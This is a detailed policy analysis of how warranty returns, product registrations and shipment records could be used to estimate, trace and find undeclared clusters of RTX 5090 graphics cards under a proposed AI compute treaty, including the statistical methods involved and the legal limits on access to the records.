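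A maker can't easily measure the failure rate from a small number of returns. Ye and Ng analysed a telecommunications product for which customers had returned 26 of 1,838 units in 18 months, a rate not far from that of graphics cards. They estimated its typical lifetime at 60 years, with a standard error of 57 years.

Chance affects the estimate much less than these unknowns do. A country that averages 300 returns a year would usually have between about 266 and 334, so with f and c fixed at 3% and 50%, the estimate would range from about 17,700 to 22,300.

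The analyst also has to define a failure the same way throughout. Wu cites a figure that technicians can't find anything wrong in 45% of reported faults in electronic products. If that were true of the 300 returns, only 165 cards would really have failed, and the estimate would drop to 11,000. The estimate needs no correction if f comes from a count of claims that includes the same false alarms, because the two errors cancel out.

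An analyst could measure c by copying the tracked group in the study by Wang and colleagues, using a survey instead of sensors. At a 3% failure rate, the analyst would need to survey more than 1,300 randomly chosen owners to find 40 whose cards had failed in the past year. If 14 of those 40 had sent their cards to the maker, c would be 35%, with a 95% range of roughly 20% to 50%. The estimate for the country would still range from 20,000 to 50,000 cards. The survey would also need a way to find owners at random, but the maker has addresses mainly for people who have already contacted it.

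### An estimate from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake without knowing how easy they are to catch. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and later net some more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. The method also works with two lists of people or products.

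Suppose the board partner has 4,000 registrations from a country and 300 returns, and 60 serial numbers appear on both lists. A fifth of the returned cards had been registered. If returned cards are typical, owners have registered a fifth of all the cards in the country, so the total is five times 4,000, or 20,000. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, the formula is

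N = n1 × n2 / m = 4,000 × 300 / 60 = 20,000

The analyst can make this estimate without knowing the failure rate, the registration rate or the share of failures that reach the maker. But the two lists together contain only 4,240 different cards, so the other 15,760 are inferred. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains that the smaller the chance of appearing on any list, the more the analyst has to scale up the observed count. Chance alone could easily have produced an overlap from 46 to 74, which would put the estimate between about 16,000 and 26,000.

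*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies more advanced versions of the method to deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the simple version. The population stays the same between the two lists, everyone has an equal chance of appearing, the lists are independent, and they are matched without error. All four assumptions are questionable when the method is applied to graphics cards.

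One source of error is that registered cards may leave the country, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose owners have since sold 1,000 of the 4,000 registered cards abroad. The 60 matches then come from the 3,000 that stayed, so the estimate should be 3,000 × 300 / 60 = 15,000. An analyst who didn't know about the exports would still use 4,000 and get 20,000.

Mistakes in matching usually push the estimate up too. If typing errors or faded labels hid six of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 22,222. Duplicates are a smaller problem. OPSS found 298 repeated serial numbers among the registered Whirlpool dryers, and CPSC heard of buyers who registered both online and by post.

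Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. People organised enough to register a card are probably also more likely to claim when it breaks. If the overlap is 90 instead of 60, the estimate falls to 4,000 × 300 / 90 = 13,333, even though the country has 20,000 cards. Registered cards would only have to come back about 1.7 times as often as unregistered ones to cause this error. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that two lists in public health and demography are often linked in this way, and that the result is an undercount.

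Warranty terms can create the same link. GIGABYTE gives a fourth year of cover for registering some cards, so in that year only registered owners have a reason to return one. TechPowerUp reported that EVGA had stopped accepting standard returns from owners who hadn't registered. Under that rule, every returned card would be on both lists, m would equal n2, and the formula would give 4,000 cards, which is the number of registrations. An analyst could partly fix this by ignoring registrations made shortly before the owner asked for a repair.

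According to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023), the lists alone cannot be used to verify that they are independent. One remedy is to split the population into groups and assume independence only within each group.

Suppose half of the 20,000 cards belong to careful owners, who register 35% of them and return 2.5% in a year. The other half belong to careless owners, who register 5% and return 0.5%. Within each group, registering has no effect on returning. The lists still contain 4,000 registrations and 300 returns, but about 90 cards are on both, nearly all of them from careful owners. The combined lists therefore give an estimate of 13,333, which is too low. Estimating the two groups separately gives about 10,000 cards for each, which adds up to the correct total.

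Registration forms don't record whether an owner is careful. An analyst could split the lists by brand, year of purchase or type of buyer and hope that these capture most of the difference. Splitting also leaves few matches in each group. Only two or three of the careless owners' cards would appear on both lists, so the estimate of how many cards they own would be 12,500 with two matches and 8,333 with three.

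### Which way each bias pushes

Nobody appears to have measured these biases for graphics cards. The directions of bias in this table follow from the warranty terms and the two formulas.

| Source of bias | Estimate from returns | Estimate from two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand cards that stay in the country | Too low, because many warranties exclude the new owner | Little effect if owners resell registered and unregistered cards equally often |
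| Cards exported after registration | Little effect | Too high |
| Returns through shops | Too low if the shop settles the claim itself | Too low if registered owners are likelier to go straight to the maker |
| Expired warranties | Too low | Too low if registration extends the warranty |
| Parallel imports | Too low where the cards are now | Too low where the cards are now |
| Firms that keep spares | Too low | Too low if the firms don't register either |
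| Heavy use | Too high if the owners return failed cards | Too high if those owners also rarely register |
| Owners who avoid the maker | Too low | Too low |

Second-hand cards affect the two methods differently because only the two-list formula is protected against some gaps in the returns. A group of cards can be missing from the returns without causing much error, as long as the share of registered cards in the group is the same as in the rest of the country. The missing returns then shrink n2 and m by the same proportion, so the estimate stays the same.

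Heavy use can produce a large error in the other direction. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cards around the clock, 9% of them fail in a year, and it returns every failed card. An analyst who assumes ordinary use would estimate from those 90 returns that the company has 90 / (0.03 × 0.5) = 6,000 cards. If the company instead replaces failed cards from its own spares and returns none, the estimate would be zero. The analyst would need to know how the company handles repairs to tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

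Returns through shops can also make cards appear to be in the wrong country. If a Belgian shop sends its faulty cards to a distributor in the Netherlands, and the maker records only the distributor's address, the estimate will be too low for Belgium and too high for the Netherlands. The total for the two countries will be unaffected.

Most of the biases in the table lower the estimates, so both estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, especially in a country like China, where many of the fastest cards are parallel imports with no valid warranty. Comparing one year with the next is more reliable than using either year's total, because a constant bias largely cancels out. If returns from a country double while the warranty terms, the average age of the cards and the failure rate stay the same, the number of cards there has probably risen a lot, even if the totals are unknown.

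### Cards on no list

Now suppose the country also has a company with 5,000 RTX 5090s that it never registers and never sends back. The true total is 25,000. The partner still has 4,000 registrations, 300 returns and 60 cards on both lists, so the two-list formula still gives 20,000, as it would however many cards the company had. The formula uses the owners on one list to learn about owners missing from the other, which only works for owners who had some chance of appearing. This is why the Gaza paper assumes that everyone has an above-zero chance of appearing.

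The estimate from returns probably has the same problem, even though c is supposed to cover all failures, including the company's. With 25,000 cards and a 3% failure rate, 750 cards fail in a year and 300 reach the maker, so the correct value of c is 40%. Dividing the 300 returns by 0.03 × 0.4 gives 25,000. But the analyst would most likely get c from a survey of ordinary owners, who would report 50%. The company would be unlikely to answer the survey, since it hides its cards from the maker, and the estimate would come out at 20,000.

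Better records of other owners' cards don't help the analyst count the company's. If every gamer in the country registered, the analyst would know almost exactly how many cards gamers have, but still wouldn't know how many the company has. The range of 16,000 to 26,000 doesn't account for the company's cards either, because it reflects only chance variation in which ordinary cards were on both lists.

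The analyst could compare the estimate with a count that doesn't depend on owners. Suppose the partner's shipment records show that it sent 25,000 cards to the country, 5,000 more than the estimate. The extra cards could be in the company's server room, on shop shelves, in another country or in a landfill. The difference could also be due to chance, since 25,000 is within the estimate's margin of error. If the company smuggled its cards in, the country's shipment count would leave them out too, so the comparison wouldn't reveal them.

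## Looking for an unknown concentration of cards

The two-list formula misses a company that never contacts the maker, however many RTX 5090s it has. But someone can search for that company without a correct national total by looking for oddities in the files, such as an address with unusually many broken cards or a production lot with unusually few.

An analyst with a maker's records could run three tests:

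| Test | What would look odd | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-return test | Several returns from one name, address or run of serial numbers | RMA files with serial numbers and contact details |
| Area test | More returns from an area than its known cards would produce | RMA files by postcode, and a separate count of the cards in each area |
| Lot test | A lot with too few claims, or with claims from the wrong region | RMA files matched to production and shipment records |

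### How many returns chance would produce

Like the earlier estimate from returns, these calculations assume that 3% of cards fail each year and that half of those reach the maker, so each card has a 1.5% chance of producing a return in a year. The average number of returns is proportional to each of the two assumed rates.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count of a rare event when the average count is known. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k events is

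P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. A site with 75 cards has an average of 75 × 0.015, or about 1.1 returns a year. The formula gives it a 32% chance of no returns in a year, 37% of one, 21% of two and 10% of three or more.

The formula assumes that cards fail independently. In a server room, a power surge or a broken air conditioner could damage several cards at once, so a real site would have more years with no returns, and more years with many, than these figures suggest.

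### Several returns from one address

A site with 10,000 RTX 5090s would send back about 150 cards a year, and one with 1,000 would send back about 15. Either would stand out in any file of returns sorted by address, as long as the owner made claims the way other owners do.

Smaller sites are harder to find, and some would matter under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that owners declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored facility. It defines this threshold as 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to Nvidia, an RTX 5090 performs 209.5 trillion of these per second if it keeps its running totals in 32 bits, as AI training normally requires. At that speed, about 75 cards would match 16 H100s.

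The treaty could also cover a site with about half as many cards. The RTX 5090 is twice as fast when it keeps its totals in 16 bits, and at that speed 38 cards would exceed the threshold. The draft also has a separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, and 41 cards with 32 gigabytes each would exceed it.

| RTX 5090s at one address | Average returns in a year | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
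| 10,000 | 150 | Practically certain |
| 1,000 | 15 | Practically certain |
| 75 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 38 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.015 | About 1 in 2 million |

An owner with one card can make two returns in a year if the repaired card or its replacement also fails. Among a million such owners, about 110 would make two returns in a year, and fewer than one would make three.

If there are also 20 unknown sites with 75 cards each, a list of every address with at least two returns in a year will contain about 110 households and six of the sites. Requiring three returns removes almost all the households but leaves only two of the sites. Counting returns over the full three years of a typical warranty works better. About 15 households and 13 of the sites would have three or more returns in that time.

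Real files would contain more innocent repeats than this. A badly repaired card is more likely than average to be returned again, and some households have two computers. A phone call could settle many of these cases, since someone whose only card has failed three times will probably be happy to discuss it.

Waiting three years is a problem if the aim is to stop a training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs of more than 10^24 operations. One RTX 5090 would need about 151 years to do that many at its peak speed with 32-bit accumulation, so a group of them would need a combined 151 card-years. At 1.5% per card per year, the maker would receive about 2.3 returns on average during the run, whether 75 cards took two years or 5,000 cards took 11 days. Real runs are slower than the peak, and constant use may break more cards, so the true number could be several times higher. Even so, a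 large cluster could finish a prohibited run before the maker had recorded more than a handful of returns.

The best evidence that a maker can spot clusters like these comes from warranty fraud. Inquirer Technology's *Chinese man guilty of defrauding Apple out of 1,500 iPhones* (2019) describes a former student in Oregon who submitted about 3,000 fake iPhones over two years. In June 2017, Apple's lawyers wrote to an address in Corvallis that had been the source of 150 claims. A group of 10,000 RTX 5090s would produce the same number of claims in a year.

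Those 150 claims were only about 5% of the 3,069 that Apple's records eventually linked to the same person by name, mailing address, email address or internet address, according to Gizmodo. An analyst who compared only postal addresses would have found far fewer claims. A card maker would need the same range of details. O'Reilly's *Detailed Claim Data*, an appendix to a guide on warranty fraud, recommends collecting the customer's name and contact information with each claim.

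A scheme can last for years even when it involves many linked claims. The IRS's *Two Chinese nationals sentenced to federal prison* (2026) describes a group whose false returns to Apple ran from at least December 2015 to March 2024 and cost the company at least $16.2 million. Apple had a strong reason to look for these claims because it was losing money on them. A card maker has much less reason to look for a customer who returns three genuinely broken cards.

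Runs of serial numbers are useful mainly for connecting claims made under different names. Any 75 cards with neighbouring serial numbers would produce about 1.1 returns a year, whether they were in one room or in 75 homes, so three returns from a run don't by themselves suggest a single owner. They could also come from a bad batch. But if the three cards came back from the same town, and most of the lot went to other countries, a single buyer becomes more likely.

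### Repair shops, dealers, cafés and studios

Most addresses with several returns would belong to ordinary businesses. A dealer that has sold 1,000 RTX 5090s and forwards its customers' claims would send the maker about 15 cards a year, as many as a site running 1,000 of them. A repair shop could send more, because people bring it cards they bought elsewhere.

If a country has 300 dealers, repairers and system builders that each forward at least three cards a year, they will far outnumber the two hidden sites that the test finds in its first year. The maker can exclude businesses with trade accounts and use receipts to help identify the other forwarders. Cards forwarded by a repair shop should have receipts in many names, from several shops and dates, while receipts for a company's own cards are more likely to show one buyer and a few large orders.

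Gaming cafés and animation studios are harder to rule out, because they also own many cards and often buy them together. A café with 75 computers would have the same returns and the same kind of receipts as an AI company with 75 cards. Most cafés would choose cheaper cards than the RTX 5090, so finding that model is some evidence against a café, but a studio that renders films has good reason to buy the fastest cards.

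The studio is a false alarm if the analyst is looking for secret AI training. But Scher and colleagues define a cluster by its computing power and memory rather than its use, so a studio with 76 RTX 5090s in one building would have to declare them. If the analyst is looking for clusters that meet this definition, the repeat-return test would have correctly identified the studio.

### More returns than an area's cards should produce

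The area test can combine claims that share only a postcode. A town with 2,000 known RTX 5090s should produce about 30 returns a year. If a company there has another 1,000 unknown cards, the average rises to 45. Without those extra cards, about one such town in 160 would still have 45 or more returns in a given year by chance. In a country with 400 such towns and no unknown cards, two or three would reach that number in an average year.

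The test works less well in larger areas. A city with 50,000 known cards should produce 750 returns, but chance would often move that number by 25 or more in either direction, so the company's 15 extra returns would not stand out. A site with 75 cards would add only one return, too few to notice even in the town.

An error in the count of known cards can mislead the analyst more than random variation in returns. If the count for the city is 10,000 too low, ordinary gamers will produce 150 unexpected returns, as many as a hidden site with 10,000 cards would. Estimates based on registrations can easily be off by that much.

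The source of the count also determines which cards the test can find. If the analyst adds up deliveries to the city's shops, the count already includes any cards the company bought locally, so their returns won't look like an excess and the test would find only cards that came from elsewhere. An estimate based on the area's own returns would be useless, because the hidden cards would raise the expected number of returns along with the actual number.

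Comparing an area with its own past avoids some of these problems. A town that goes from 30 returns to 45 deserves more attention than one that has 45 every year, although the rise might only mean that shops there sold more cards. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a monitoring method for catching defective products early. It recalculates its alarm level each period to allow for changing sales while keeping the rate of false alarms fixed. An analyst could apply it to areas, but would need local sales figures.

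### Lots with too few claims

The lot test is meant to find cards missing from the claims. A lot of 2,000 cards should yield 30 claims a year. The chance of five or fewer is about 2 in 100 million, so a lot with only five claims almost certainly differs from the others in some way.

A lot can have few claims even if nobody diverted the cards. It might still be in a warehouse, or in a country where shops settle most claims themselves. The cards might also be unusually reliable. If only 1% of them fail in a year, the expected number of claims falls to ten, and the chance of five or fewer rises to about 7%. The analyst should therefore compare the lot with others of the same model that the maker shipped to the same distributor at about the same time.

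A smaller diversion is much harder to detect. If a trader diverts a fifth of the lot to a country where nobody files claims, the other 1,600 cards should yield 24 claims, but about one in six ordinary lots would also have 24 or fewer.

Testing many lots at once makes this harder still. Among 5,000 lots, nearly 800 would have 24 or fewer claims by chance, too many for an analyst to investigate. Flagging only lots with 14 or fewer would cut the false alarms to about five. But a lot that had lost a fifth of its cards would have only a 2% chance of being flagged, and one that had lost half would have a 47% chance.

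Computer makers already handle testing on this scale. Yashchin (2010), in *Computational and Monte-Carlo Aspects of Systems for Monitoring Reliability Data*, describes IBM's methods for monitoring PC warranty data, which can easily involve 100,000 parallel checks. The analyst sets the chance of a false alarm for each check in advance, typically below 1%. At 1%, 100,000 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so a small team would have to choose a much lower figure.

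The system looks for parts that fail too often, but an analyst could reverse it to look for lots that are too quiet. Its basic tool is a running total that ignores ordinary ups and downs but grows when small differences all point the same way. Suppose an ordinary lot yields 30 claims and a lot missing a fifth of its cards yields 24. The analyst takes the midpoint, 27, and after each lot calculates

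new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 27 − claims from this lot)

An ordinary lot lowers the total by three on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. A lot that has lost a fifth of its cards raises it by three on average. If a distributor's next ten lots have all lost a fifth of their cards, the total should climb to about 30. IBM's system sets its alarm level by simulating about 2,000 histories in which nothing is wrong and recording how high the total goes.

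This works because the evidence adds up across lots. Ten ordinary lots should yield 300 claims in total, and ten that have each lost a fifth should yield 240. Ten ordinary lots have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of yielding 240 or fewer, even though no single lot would look strange on its own.

Yashchin also warns that figures for recent batches keep changing as new failures come in. A batch that shipped in October will show few failures in December because the cards have had little time to fail. The test is more reliable once a batch has been on sale for a year or more, but by then anyone who diverted the cards has had them for a long time.

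Registrations could reveal a shortfall sooner than claims, because there are more of them. If owners normally register 20% of a brand's cards, a lot of 2,000 should have 400 registrations, and a lot that has lost a fifth of its cards should have 320. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance. But registration rates vary widely between shops, so the comparison would be fair only between lots sold through the same shops.

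### Claims from the wrong region

A claim can also be suspicious because of where it comes from, so the analyst compares the address on each claim with the region in the shipment record and looks for lots with several mismatches in the same place. Many manufacturers already run such checks. In KPMG's *Gray markets* (2016), a survey of nine technology manufacturers along with resellers and distributors, 90% of the manufacturers reported using serial numbers to identify counterfeits or goods sold outside the authorized channel.

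Some warranty claims come from abroad because the owner emigrated or sold the card second-hand. If 1% of a German lot of 2,000 cards leaves the country this way, those 20 cards should produce about 0.3 claims a year at the usual rate. Three or more claims in a year would happen by chance in about one lot in 280, or about 18 of 5,000 lots. Few of those 18 would have all three claims from the same city, so three claims from one city would be a much stronger sign that somebody had moved the cards together.

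Regional warranties limit how often this happens. Suppose a trader sends 400 cards from the lot to Shenzhen, where 12 fail in a year. If only one owner in 20 contacts the maker, as in the earlier comparison with Denver, the maker will receive an average of 0.6 reports a year from these cards, with a 55% chance of receiving none.

The number of cards that appear in warranty records also depends on whether the maker honours warranties on cards sold through unauthorized channels. KPMG notes that manufacturers sometimes honour warranties on such goods to keep customers loyal. A maker that did this in Shenzhen would lose money on repairs but get much better evidence of where its cards had gone.

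### What it costs never to claim

All of these calculations assume that large owners make warranty claims about as often as gamers do. An owner who wants to stay hidden can choose never to make one, so the usefulness of the tests depends partly on how much that would cost the owner.

The amount chip companies set aside for future claims is one guide to the cost. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) reports that AMD set aside 1.03% of its product sales in 2025, while Nvidia set aside between 0.47% and 1.97%, depending on the quarter. Spread over a three-year warranty, these rates come to about 0.2% to 0.7% of the purchase price per year.

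These figures are probably too low for the owner of a gaming card, because they reflect what a repair costs the manufacturer, which gets its own chips at cost. Nvidia's figures are also a poor guide to gaming cards, because the money it added in 2024 was mainly for the part of its business that includes AI, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses*.

An owner without a warranty can face a far higher bill. Tom's Hardware's *Asus quotes customer $3,350 repair bill for RTX 5090* describes a card that Asus wouldn't repair under warranty because of a small crack. The original quote was more than the card was worth, so the owner would have been better off buying a new one, although Asus later offered half off.

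If the owner has to replace every failed card, going without a warranty costs 3% of the hardware's price per year. That would rise to 9% if running cards around the clock tripled their failure rate, or fall to 0.3% if independent repairers could fix every card for a tenth of its price, the rate one Shenzhen firm charged for data-centre GPUs. Shops sell cover at prices in the same range. In the forum thread *ROG-STRIX-RTX3080*, a parent says their son paid $120 for a two-year plan on a card that cost over $900. That is a little under 7% a year, including the shop's profit.

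Replacing 3% of 75 RTX 5090s each year, at $3,000 a card, would cost $6,750. Nvidia rates the card at 575 watts, so running all 75 at full power for a year would cost about $38,000 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that can pay for the electricity can afford to replace two or three cards a year.

Companies that run gaming cards in server rooms would often lose nothing by staying silent, since many warranties exclude that use. But Warranty Week notes that running AI programs usually counts as normal use in itself. The owners with the most to lose are therefore small firms that run AI on a few ordinary desktop computers, and they matter least to an inspector.

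### What the tests show if the owner stays silent

The repeat-return test cannot detect cards whose owner never files a warranty claim. A site with 10,000 such cards produces no returns, just like a site with none. The area test fails too, because the hidden cards add no returns to the area's total.

The lot test can still detect an owner who never files claims, because none of that owner's cards appear in the claims. If one company bought an entire lot of 2,000 cards and never filed a claim, the lot would have no claims in a year when 30 were expected. The chance of an ordinary lot having no claims that year is about 1 in 10 trillion.

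Few buyers would take an entire lot, though. If the company bought 75 cards from the lot, the expected number of claims would fall from 30 to 28.9, which nobody could detect. Even 10,000 cards would be hard to detect if 200 came from each of 50 lots, because each lot would yield about 27 claims instead of 30.

If all 50 lots went through one distributor, the analyst could add them together. The analyst would expect 1,500 claims but see only about 1,350, a drop that chance would produce about once in 23,000 tries. But the same drop would occur if that distributor's customers sent 45% of their broken cards to the maker instead of 50%. Adding the lots together removes most of the uncertainty due to chance, but the analyst would be no more certain about how often owners return broken cards.

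The result also doesn't include an address. A lot with few registrations or repair returns can be traced to a distributor and perhaps to a buyer, but the cards could be anywhere.

Scher and colleagues reach a similar judgement about small clusters. For a government searching its own country, they rate supply-chain tracking very useful for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16. For those smaller clusters, they give higher ratings to mandatory reporting, sting operations and monitoring of the black market, which includes the repair trade. Broken cards that an owner never returns to the maker might still turn up there.

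### From a flag to a visit

A flag from any of these tests is a reason to look further, and it makes sense to start with checks that disturb nobody. For a repeat return, the maker can check whether its files describe several cards or one card that keeps failing. For a quiet lot, it can ask the distributor whether the cards have sold, and compare claims with registrations. If a lot has few claims but the usual number of registrations, the cards are probably just reliable, but a lot with few of both deserves a closer look.

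The next step is to find out who bought the cards. KPMG recommends that manufacturers visit their trading partners and compare the sales data in each partner's live system with what the partner reported. For a quiet lot, the comparison could show that a large order went to a customer the distributor never mentioned. The manufacturers in the survey also made site visits and credit checks, and a growing number bought goods anonymously to see which partners would break the rules.

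Somebody eventually has to inspect the site. Scher and colleagues describe inspections as the way to confirm or disprove suspicions raised by other methods. They consider inspections very useful for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or more and somewhat useful for clusters of 16. An inspector would easily recognise a large data centre from the inside, but might not recognise a room with 75 gaming cards as a cluster. Those cards would use about 43 kilowatts, far below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect power monitoring to help.

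An inspector who finds the cards can count them and compare their serial numbers with those in the flagged lot. If they match, inspectors can next look into the distributor's other sales from that lot. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors install security cameras to make sure the counted chips stay in place.

Each visit uses resources, so the number of false alarms matters. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council would have to approve surprise inspections, and its initial members, the United States and China, would both have to agree. They might agree to visit a company that bought an entire lot of graphics cards and never made a warranty claim, but they are unlikely to agree to visit 15 households and 13 companies because each had sent back three cards.

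## Legal access to the records, and rules that would make them more useful

A maker can run all of these searches on its own files. Anyone else must first get the files from companies in several countries, and some of those companies may not be allowed to share them. The law also affects what the files contain, because it determines which records companies must keep and which broken cards they may repair.

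### Who can get the files today

A board partner's distribution agreements often let it audit a distributor's books, and it can stop supplying a distributor that refuses. The audit normally goes no further than the distributor's invoices, because the partner has no contract with the shops the distributor sells to. Under European Union competition law, a supplier generally can't stop a distributor from accepting unsolicited orders from other member states, and the European Commission's guidelines treat serial-number tracking as a sign that a supplier may be trying to. Tracking cards to catch exports to China should be safe, but a maker may be wary of recording which member state each card ends up in.

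US officials have stronger powers. *Part 762*, the record-keeping rules in BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets officials ask a company in the United States for any record the regulations require it to keep. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants, which also cover records the regulations don't require the company to keep.

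American courts usually enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority over the matter, the demand is specific and the records are relevant. A demand for all records about one serial number should meet these conditions easily, but it would be harder to defend a demand for every RTX 5090 registration in the country.

ASUS, MSI and Gigabyte have their head offices in Taiwan, where a US court order has no direct force. Part 762 obliges companies abroad to produce any records that the EAR require them to keep, but BIS's real leverage comes from *Part 764*, the chapter on enforcement, which allows it to cut a violator off from goods that fall under the regulations. Losing access to Nvidia's GPUs would leave a board partner with very little to sell.

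Other governments have similar powers over companies on their own territory. EU law requires exporters of goods on its control list to keep records for at least five years and lets national authorities inspect those records. German customs could use German law to get a Munich distributor's invoices, but would need Taiwan's help, or MSI's goodwill, to find out which distributor received the card.

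No treaty now in force gives an inspector the right to see any of these files. A likely model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which companies report to their own government, which passes declarations on to the international inspectorate. That arrangement works badly if the government is hiding something. Shipment records from makers in other countries would then be useful because the government under inspection couldn't edit them, though they would still show the wrong country for parallel imports.

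### What US law makes companies keep

Part 762 applies to exports from the United States, any later diversion that the company knows about, and other transactions under the EAR. The company has to keep contracts, correspondence, financial records and most other papers about the deal for five years from the latest of several events, including the export and any known diversion. Learning that a card has gone to China can therefore restart the five-year period.

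The duty covers records that a company makes or receives. It doesn't generally require the company to record new information, so a distributor whose invoices list "RTX 5090, quantity 200" can comply by keeping those invoices for five years, without recording any serial numbers. The exception is certain exported firearms, for which the company has to keep the serial number, make, model and calibre.

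Part 762 also lists papers that companies needn't keep, including warranty certificates, guarantee certificates and sales summaries. A warranty certificate is a document that comes with a product, so the exemption probably doesn't cover a database of registrations or a file of repair emails. It also removes only the duty to keep the papers, so a subpoena can probably reach any that a maker still has.

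Certain firearms are again an exception, because a company must keep the warranty certificate if it has an address outside the United States. BIS could extend this rule to GPUs above the export threshold by amending one line, and could define "certificate" to include an online registration.

Another gap is that the rule on searching digital images of records doesn't mention serial numbers. A company that stores its records this way must be able to find all the records of a transaction by the name of a party, a country or a document number. If an officer has only a card, the company might therefore lawfully answer that it can't search for that card's records.

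### Why diverted cards drop out of official repairs

Part 764 forbids anyone to buy, sell, transport, finance or "otherwise service" an item they know was exported illegally. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS tells companies in its guidance to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest a shipment is going to the wrong user or place. Under the regulations, being aware that something is highly probable also counts as knowing it, so a repair company can't protect itself by refusing to look.

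Suppose someone in Shenzhen asks MSI to repair an RTX 5090 that MSI shipped to a Dutch distributor. Nobody could legally have sent the card on to China without a licence. MSI's staff should therefore refuse the repair unless the owner can show a licence, even if the warranty terms allow it.

An analyst who counted completed repairs would then wrongly conclude that China had no diverted cards, and that conclusion would look more convincing if MSI obeyed the law more carefully.

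The repair requests MSI refused would correct the error, but only if MSI keeps them. Under Part 762, a company normally doesn't have to keep records of a preliminary inquiry it turns down. It does have to if a prudent exporter would expect the proposed deal to lead to a violation. A request to repair a smuggled card arguably qualifies, so a cautious maker would keep the email. The maker wouldn't have to show it to BIS, because reporting other people's violations is voluntary under Part 764. But a company that hides a significant violation of its own risks a heavier penalty.

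eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* allows a company to export one-for-one replacement parts for lawfully exported hardware without a new licence. Under BIS's *Part 740*, this exception is available for controlled AI chips, even in China, but anyone who knows of a violation can't use it. A Chinese university that lawfully bought an A100 server in 2021 might therefore still get a replacement part, but the owner of a smuggled H100 can't.

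A supplier that follows the conditions of the exception should end up with a matched record of the old part and the new one. The supplier must either have exported the original equipment itself or confirm that the original export was lawful, and the serial number is the obvious place to start checking. The customer must destroy the old part or return it promptly, and the supplier can't send extra parts as spares.

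For explosives detectors and military goods, the supplier must also record where the repaired item is and who received it. This requirement does not cover GPUs. Extending it to them would give BIS an address for every GPU repair under the exception, though the exception is meant only for lawful hardware.

BIS could also license makers to accept a suspected smuggled card, record who sent it and hold the card, so that refusal is no longer treated as the only safe response. Owners would soon learn not to send such cards, so this would probably work best at first, or on people who don't know that their card was imported.

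### Privacy law in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a serial number as personal data once a file links it to a person. The regulation mostly doesn't cover records that name only a company, so it gives a gamer with one card more protection than a firm with 500.

Under the GDPR, MSI can't freely reuse an address that an owner gave it for returning a repaired card. It can answer a valid demand under German law about a particular card, and it may be able to report a suspected crime on its own initiative. Handing over every German owner's address so that someone can look for patterns would need a much stronger legal basis, most likely a new law that limits the search. MSI also can't keep addresses indefinitely in case they become useful. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

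Under the GDPR, a company can give personal data to American investigators in response to a subpoena only if the demand rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, or if the transfer meets one of the law's other conditions. The investigators would usually do better to ask their German counterparts for help, though that takes longer.

American law is more permissive. It relies mainly on state privacy laws and industry-specific rules. California lets people ask a business to delete their data, but the business can keep what it needs to honour a written warranty, and it can comply with a subpoena. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, the Constitution generally doesn't protect the privacy of records that people have given to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception by requiring police to get a warrant for a week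 of a phone's location history. A warranty file with two addresses in three years reveals far less about a person's movements. Frequent location signals from a chip are slightly more comparable to phone records, although a graphics card in a desktop computer doesn't travel with its owner.

Chinese law restricts foreign authorities' access to the most revealing files. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, and the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule. Without that approval, the Shenzhen firms that repair smuggled H100s couldn't lawfully give their records to BIS even if they wanted to. Chinese authorities can demand the records, but they have little reason to help enforce American export controls. If China had joined a treaty, its officials would at least have the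 power to collect the evidence.

The case for giving investigators access is strongest when they already have a card. They need the history of one serial number, and the person it leads to may be a witness or a suspect in a serious crime. The records also exist already, so the search requires no new data collection.

Privacy objections are strongest against bulk searches, because nearly everyone in the files is a gamer who wanted a working card. MSI and Zotac have both left repair records open to search engines, and burglars could use a list of addresses of people who own an RTX 5090. Officials who obtain such a list may also find other uses for it.

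The three tasks need different amounts of personal data. Estimating needs no names, and tracing needs only the names connected to one card. Searching needs everyone's address, but the maker could run the search itself and hand over only the results. In the earlier example with a million owners, an agency that asked for addresses with three or more returns in three years would receive 28 addresses. A court could review a list that short, and the other owners' details would stay with the maker.

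### Micro Center's form

Micro Center's export declaration in October 2026 collected a lot of personal information but still left the graphics card hard to trace. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* describes a customer who bought a PowerSpec Ai90, a ready-built PC with an RTX 5090. The shop scanned the customer's driving licence, and the store manager said the process was two days old.

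According to *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, the form asks for the buyer's full legal name, address, photo ID, phone number and email. If someone else will use the product, the buyer must also say who that person is, where it will be installed and what it will be used for. The report adds that the form doesn't record the GPU's serial number and that Micro Center had not commented.

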